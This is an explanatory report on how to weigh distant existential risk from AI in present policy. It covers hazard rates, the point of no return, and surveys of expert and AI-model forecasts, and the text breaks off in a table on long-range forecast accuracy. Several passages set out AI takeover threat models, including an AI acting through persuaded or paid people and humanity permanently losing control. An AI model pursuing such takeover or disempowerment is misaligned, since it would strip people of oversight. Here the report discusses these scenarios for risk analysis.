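# How to judge whether a distant existential risk from AI should shape policy today

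## What makes a risk distant, and what the question asks

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to another loss from which humanity never recovers. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wider audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

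Researchers disagree about how likely such an outcome is, and just as much about when it might come. Some people who take the danger seriously expect it only after decades in which AI does little that looks threatening. Laws, treaties and research programmes take money and attention that governments could use for other problems today. The question is when a danger that far off should change what governments do now.

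A risk counts as distant if most of its harm would occur more than about twenty years from now. This cut-off is a convention, but it is useful because twenty years, or five American presidential terms, is longer than most officials who might act will hold office.

### Existential and global catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, restates it as the threat of either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. The second part matters because extinction alone leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation,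 or a totalitarian regime might use technology to control the whole world permanently.

It is debatable whether permanent loss of control to AI counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith makes this a separate premise of his argument and grants that it can be questioned. If the AI systems that took over were sentient and flourishing, or created beings who were, an impartial observer might not call the result a catastrophe. But governments act for living people and their descendants, who would lose most of their potential if they could never again change their own course. For policy purposes, then, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, including permanent loss of control to AI.

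That definition depends mainly on permanence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses permanence to separate the strictest form of losing control over AI from forms that people could still contain or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a death toll can't replace permanence as the test, because a war might kill a billion people and leave survivors who recover, while a permanent loss of control might at first kill nobody. But Greaves observes that someone who lived through a global takeover could not be certain it would last, so nobody could fully confirm at the time that an existential catastrophe had happened.

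A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one and easier to measure. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and forecasters, defines one as an event that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people who were alive at the start. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. A study reported by the University of Queensland (2026) used a much lower threshold, counting an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

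Studies differ even in what they mean by "existential." In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that kept world population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A prosperous humanity under permanent AI control would not qualify. Readers therefore cannot compare probabilities from these studies without knowing what each one counted.

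### Risk per year and risk over a century

Forecasters usually give a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens before a stated date, called the horizon. This probability depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the cumulative probability over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

The total risk over a century is not enough to tell whether the risk is distant. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century. A hazard rate of zero for fifty years, then 1% a year for ten years, then zero again gives almost the same total for the century, about 9.6%. But roughly a fifth of the risk falls within the first twenty years in the first case, and none of it does in the second.

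The two patterns correspond to a distinction that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes from Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity stays exposed. A step risk spikes around a single event and then stops growing. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step that either ends in catastrophe or yields a system able to remove most other dangers. That is a strong assumption, since a world with many powerful AI systems might stay dangerous for a long time. Even a step risk looks like a yearly hazard to a planner who does not know when the step will come. If superintelligence has a 4% chance of arriving in a given year, and a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives, the hazard rate for that year is 1%.

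### Three dates

Calling a risk distant describes only when the harm would occur. Policy also depends on when the risk becomes visible, meaning that evidence will persuade informed people who were not already convinced, and on when it becomes too late for action to help.

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues that people who plan around AI should focus on the point of no return instead of the date an AI gains political power, which may come years later. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In another, a superhuman system is still contained in a laboratory, but rivals are about to build their own and nobody has time to make them safe.

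Protective measures must begin before the point of no return because each has a lead time, the years between the decision and its full effect. The last useful start date therefore differs between measures. If humans would lose control of AI in 2060, and a treaty takes fifteen years to negotiate and enforce, governments must start on it by 2045. A rule that takes two years can wait until 2058.

Much of the damage from climate change lies decades ahead, but measurements have already persuaded most informed people of the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, points out that because the effects lag so far behind their causes, the world could pass the point of no return long before the worst arrives. The evidence comes before that point, so if people fail to act in time, it won't be because they had no warning.

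The order changes if the harm comes late and without warning signs. Suppose AI systems behave well for forty years, and people lose control of a new, far more capable kind of system in the 2060s. In 2040, this world might look just like a safe one, and persuasive evidence would arrive together with the harm, after the last useful date for most measures. Ord described one way this could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). With cars and guns, people met weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in a single year, it could skip those smaller failures.

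Harm can also begin before anyone recognises it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover. Kokotajlo allows that a gradual loss of human control may already have started. If harm builds up this way, it has no single date, and it may already be too late for some measures to help.

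The events of September 2026 show how people can dispute the signs of a harm that may be near. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also noted that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If the warnings are right, the last useful date to act may pass while informed people are still arguing about whether there are any signs of danger.

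### Mars and the asteroid

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a comparison that has helped shape the argument over whether it is too early to act. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng put it more briefly, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He was still making the comparison two years later, when the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that talk of evil AI drew attention away from job losses.

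Ng's remark implies that the danger is far off, that nobody could yet do useful work on it, and that people would see it coming. Before Mars could be overcrowded, people would have to land, settle and multiply, and every stage would be visible and leave time to respond. Ng's timescale now looks badly wrong, since an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best existing systems already counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. His doubt about useful work has held up better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist in 2015, so anyone trying to make advanced AI safe that year had to do it without knowing what the systems would look like.

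In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell, Hawking and colleagues had made a similar comparison before Ng spoke of Mars, in the 2014 newspaper article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They imagined an alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on.

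Both of Russell's analogies assume what people dispute about AI. The asteroid has a known path and date, and every competent astronomer would accept the evidence, while the aliens send a message. Nobody profits from an asteroid, so the cost of deflecting it hardly affects the decision. Russell partly met this objection by reversing Ng's image. He wrote that AI research is more like a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe. This version shows people creating the danger themselves for the sake of real benefits, but it still assumes that the planners know what is missing.

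Russell's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed colleagues, found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, and described that span as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell answered that by this logic one should ignore climate change too. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

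### Five conditions for acting early

Neither image is a case for or against a policy. A case for adopting a particular measure now against a harm decades away must meet five conditions.

1. The risk is likely enough, on evidence good enough to use. A high probability that rests on guesswork may deserve less weight than a modest one from a method with a good record.
2. The harm still counts despite its distance. Governments commonly reduce future costs by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At 5% a year, a loss fifty years away counts for less than a tenth of the same loss today.
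3. Waiting would lose something. If the measure would work just as well ten years later, and those years would bring better evidence, a government has reason to keep its options open.
4. Action now can reach that far. The measure has to outlast changes of government and still bear on AI systems that nobody has yet designed.
5. The measure is worth its cost. The cost includes benefits of AI that people would forgo or receive later. McAleese adds a less obvious item: delaying superintelligence also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe one could remove.

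If the case for a measure fails on any one of these, it fails altogether. A treaty that has lost all force by 2050 does nothing about a catastrophe in 2070, however likely or terrible. The asteroid story is mainly about waiting, so a sceptic can still reject the case on any of the other four grounds. Ng's objection was mostly about likelihood and reach.

The thresholds vary, though. A measure with small downsides can be justified at a lower probability than one with large downsides, and waiting does more harm when a measure takes longer to prepare. So one measure against a risk can be justified now while another against the same risk is not. Founding a research field is cheap but slow. Ord recalls that AI governance was an unfamiliar idea when he first heard of it about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. A government that needs such expertise in an emergency cannot develop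 it that year. A moratorium on building superintelligence, which Ord also favours, has much larger downsides. It would postpone any benefits of the technology, and the 80,000 Hours summary of his views acknowledges that it could provoke a backlash or let computing power accumulate for a race once the ban ended. An official could consistently fund the research now and leave the ban until the danger is clearer, but might still start work at once on ways to verify a ban, because those could take years to develop.

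### Why fast progress leaves the question open

Even if AGI arrives within a few years, some of its dangers could still be distant, because its gravest effects may come later. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes a "diffusion gap" between the time AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time it actually does half of them, and gives even odds that the gap is shorter than ten years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, considers a later milestone, when AI runs its own mines, factories and power plants and could keep going if every human died. That milestone gives a reason to think some of the worst outcomes would lag behind the first AGI, although people could lose control well before AI reaches it.

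The dates are also very uncertain, even among people known for expecting AGI soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks is 2030, but that Kokotajlo sees a one-in-ten chance of it taking more than about 25 years. Ord's own median for AI able to transform the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert also placed about half of the century's risk after 2050, putting the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe in a scenario of rapid AI progress at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

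Rosenberg and colleagues found the sharpest split over timing. In the spring of 2023 they convened 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Both groups thought there was around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sample was small, and three years of rapid progress may have moved both dates. Ord doubts that evidence will settle such disagreements before the events do. He compares a government that picks whichever credible date suits it to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

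## What forecasts say about the next decade and the rest of the century

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's core as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

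### The expert panel

The median expert in LEAP's ninth survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel for forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. The rapid-progress forecasts are therefore about twelve times higher for 2030 and five times higher for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to governments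 and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before a disaster could kill 800 million people.

These experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk by 2100 to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

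The experts' published answers don't show which scenario they think they are in. In 2025 the average expert predicted that, in 2030, 23% of the panel would say AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post announcing the panel, objected that the experts had been asked to guess what other panellists would say, not to give a probability of rapid progress. The institute then reworded its report.

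The panel's dates for AGI help explain why so much of the risk comes late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey, from April and May 2026, which uses a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

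Multiplying these figures puts the overall chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Someone who accepts dates like these, and thinks AI becomes most dangerous at about the level of AGI, will expect much of the danger to fall in the second half of the century.

The experts' dates may already be too late, though. They expected that by the end of 2026 a model would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of one of Anthropic's models. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. By December 2026 the best models were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is about four years early if they succeed 80% of the time. The panel has also come to expect more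 from AI. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026. If progress is faster than the panel expected, the figures for the rapid scenario deserve more weight than the overall 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

### Forecasts by AI models, and the risk per year

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The exercise repeats weekly.

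On 10 September, the models' median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by the end of 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. Each model's forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than the model had forecast.

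For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two must therefore lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models roughly agreed and Opus 5 was close to the human experts. The three models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had worked separately, because the models have probably learned from much of the same text, and a model searching the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe may well find LEAP's. How far to trust AI forecasters depends on their record, which so far covers only short-range questions.

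Cumulative figures don't show how the risk per year changes. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe through the end of 2050 is 94%, and the chance of avoiding one through the end of 2030 is 99.53%. Dividing the first by the second gives 94.44%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 2031 to 2050 if none has happened by the end of 2030. A constant annual hazard rate *h* over those twenty years must satisfy (1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.9444, so *h* is about 0.29%. The same method gives about 0.11% a year from September 2026 to the end of 2030, and 0.14% a year from 2051 to 2100.

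| Forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2031–2050 | Per year, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AIRO models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

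According to the AIRO figures, a year in the 2030s or 2040s is about twice as dangerous as a year after 2050. But the period after 2050 is much longer, so it still accounts for about half of the century's risk (6.3 of the 12.3 percentage points). In the forecasts of LEAP's experts, 60% of the risk comes after 2050 overall, and half does in each of the two scenarios.

If the yearly risk is constant within each forecast period, about 60% of the risk in AIRO's forecast and two-thirds of the risk in LEAP's falls after 2046, so the risk only just meets the twenty-year test for being distant. The same assumption implies that the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is about 2% in the AIRO models' forecast and 0.8% in the LEAP experts' forecast. Those figures are too high if the danger builds gradually through the 2030s and 2040s, which seems likely. The AIRO models' forecast puts the risk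 in the first twelve months at only 0.01%, which implies that the yearly risk climbs steeply before 2030.

In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' hazard rate is already at its peak before 2030 and stays there until 2050, while in the slow-progress scenario it more than doubles after 2030. A government that expects rapid progress therefore can't count on a few safer years in which to prepare.

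These hazard rates come from subtracting one group median from another, and the result may not match any forecaster's opinion. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 5% for 2050 and, in the same order, 9%, 3% and 5% for 2100. The medians are 2% and 5%, as in LEAP, so they differ by three percentage points. But the forecasters added eight points, one point and nothing, so the median increase is only one point. A proper figure for the risk after 2050 would be the median of the forecasters' individual differences. The shares and yearly rates above are good enough to show that the risk is not negligible in either half of the century, but they are not precise enough to support a claim that depends on a rate of 0.14% rather than 0.10%.

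### Two groups who disagreed about this century

LEAP and AIRO stop at 2100, so people who expect the main danger after that will give a low figure, as will people who expect no danger at all. Rosenberg and colleagues separated these two groups in their 2023 experiment.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying, so the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together a smaller group to discuss the question for much longer.

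The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers started looking for this concerned group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

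For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the opposing view. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the later risk.

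The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts barely changed. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant moved from 25% to 20%. Half of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were responding more to the risk, so even that small change owed little to the sceptics' arguments. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The organisers had picked people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The fact that the gap persisted is more informative, because by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

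One participant then suggested asking about other outcomes and longer periods. The wider set included extinction, a halving of the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
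| Death of more than 60% of people within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the wider set | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider set | 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the wider set | 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set | All 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' median forecasts for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. This can happen because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.

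If the period still ends in 2100 but the forecasts cover a broader outcome, the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' falls from more than 160 to less than five, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 27. The difference shrinks on both measures only when the period is extended to a thousand years, which narrows the gap to ten points.

The sceptics' figure rises so much when the outcome is widened because they mainly doubt extinction. For AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. But for a large drop in well-being because people misuse AI, the sceptics gave 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. Sceptics could also imagine AI causing wars or economic disasters from which civilisation later recovers, which would not count as existential catastrophes.

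The time frame matters because the sceptics expected most of the same events as the concerned group, but later. One sceptic said the risk would look substantially different over the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, since AI far beyond human ability would take longer to develop than others expect, and its goals would take time to go wrong. The concerned group put almost all of its probability before 2100 and almost none after, which is the pattern of a step risk.

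The same difference led the sceptics to forecast that AI would displace humans in 2450, and the concerned group to forecast 2045. The threshold for displacement was high, because AI would need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", and some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

Ten percentage points is a small gap between groups that had disagreed so sharply, but the agreement has limited practical value. Over a thousand years, even a yearly chance of 0.035% adds up to about 30%, and nobody can have a track record on questions about the year 3023. For a government, the timing of the danger matters more than its total probability. A treaty with a lead time of fifteen years has to start by 2030 if AI will displace humans in 2045, but it can wait for centuries if the date is 2450.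 Even so, the sceptics' own forecast of a 7.6% chance of grave outcomes before 2100 is a reason not to delay every measure that long.

### Why they disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to four questions: how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill every human, and how well society will respond.

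The sceptics argued that AI able to do 95% of human cognitive work would still leave a long tail of important tasks to people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They expected robotics to lag behind, and businesses to take years to adopt what laboratories could already build. The concerned group replied that existing methods might be enough, and that human-level AI would speed up further research. The groups disagreed just as much about economic growth. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, while the median concerned participant gave 43%.

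Even if the participants had agreed about growth, they would still have disagreed about risk. Ten of the 22 thought such a boom would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. Some argued that a boom would show that people could control powerful AI, while others argued that any AI that useful would also be dangerous.

Many sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool, or to pursue aims that people or other AI systems could keep in check. They also doubted that AI could kill everyone, because some people live in remote places and an AI would need machines that work in the physical world. The concerned group thought an AI could act without robots of its own, through computers and the people it paid or persuaded.

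The sceptics trusted people to notice danger and act on it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason, while the concerned group's median was 4%. In LEAP's more recent ninth survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This supports the sceptics only a little, because blocking one product is a much smaller step than keeping a whole class of AI out of use.

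On these four matters, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many other large mammals after humans reached their continents. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and eight weeks of argument did not move people from one to the other.

The sceptics were still concerned, however. Their median forecast was a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die by 2100, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high".

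Their remarks suggest that the dispute over probability matters less than it first appears, at least for cheap measures. But the second sceptic went too far, because governments considering a ban or another expensive measure still need to know which group is closer to the truth.

### How definitions change the numbers

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published figures that look far more alarming than LEAP's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September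 2030.

The average forecast probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations and governments took no further measures against them. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. LEAP's median forecast probability of a global catastrophe by the same year was 0.3%.

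Much of the difference comes from the lower threshold for "catastrophic", which a million deaths could meet, as could $100 billion in losses with no deaths. That loss is about five times the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported to the FBI in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. False information can plausibly do that much damage, but it is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

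The 24 probabilities can't be added together either, because one disaster could fall under several headings. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. When they asked forecasters to assume that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and that for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell from about 17% to 9%.

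In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with 2% for a global catastrophe. Superforecasters put the chance of the smaller event at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that year.

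Differences in definition don't fully explain why these estimates differ. LEAP used a far lower threshold for deaths, fifty rather than a million, and the same financial threshold, yet its 16% for all of AI's dangers together is below the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for one category. Some of the gap may arise because Saeri and colleagues included a wider range of harms, such as damage to democracy, and LEAP asked about a single event. But who was asked probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, that some had volunteered, and that each rated only the risks in their own field, where they may have been most worried.

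Selection matters even more in a survey of AI safety leaders from February 2026. The organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question counts permanent loss of control by itself, unlike Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, and that can change an answer a great deal. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

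The leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, compared with 2050 for LEAP's experts. The leaders' definition covered more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, which should make their date later and narrow the gap. LEAP's definition required a commercial product that beats very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. Those requirements should make LEAP's date later and widen the gap, so the definitions might account for some of the seventeen years. Selection might also explain part of it, because the organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, and someone who expects AGI in the second half of the century has less reason to choose that work.

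## How accurate forecasts made decades ahead have been

Forecasters who estimate AI risk in 2050 or 2100 have mostly earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about a year. How much weight their estimates deserve depends on how well anyone can forecast decades ahead, which few people have checked.

### Why the record is thin

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts when making grants. Ideally, researchers would ask forecasters many precise questions and wait at least a decade to see whether they were right. Muehlhauser instead looked for old forecasts that he could score immediately and commissioned a new study of them, but he learned little from either.

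Many of the old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that weather forecasts would be "reliable" by 1988 at the latest, with no standard given for reliability. Another from that year was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could mean robots as clever as people or a program that only does well on IQ tests. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check, and it was slightly too high.

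Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody kept the right figures. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The people who checked it found two sources for the actual number, but these disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. There was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether accurate forecasts reflected skill or easy questions. As far as he could find, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to score the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

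Modern tournaments avoid most of these faults, but their questions look much less than a decade ahead. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the contest that identified the first superforecasters, looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reproduced a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows roughly how often forecasters favoured the outcome that later occurred. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but similar accuracy at four months and a year is weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

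Philip Tetlock, who led the project, was more pessimistic. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy had declined towards chance at five years, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. That research also included some forecasts 25 years ahead, which nobody could score in full until 2022.

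### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Each person estimated the chance that particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine or a province leaving Canada.

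The researchers picked outcomes that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland where the answer was obvious. They counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally or, in 1997, had written about it. That gave them four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear and nine border specialists in 1997. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to enter zero, and 65% of answers were zero.

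The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a rule that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so to beat the rule a forecaster had to be good at distinguishing countries where the event was more likely from those where it was less likely.

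| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: rule using hindsight | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: rule using hindsight | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

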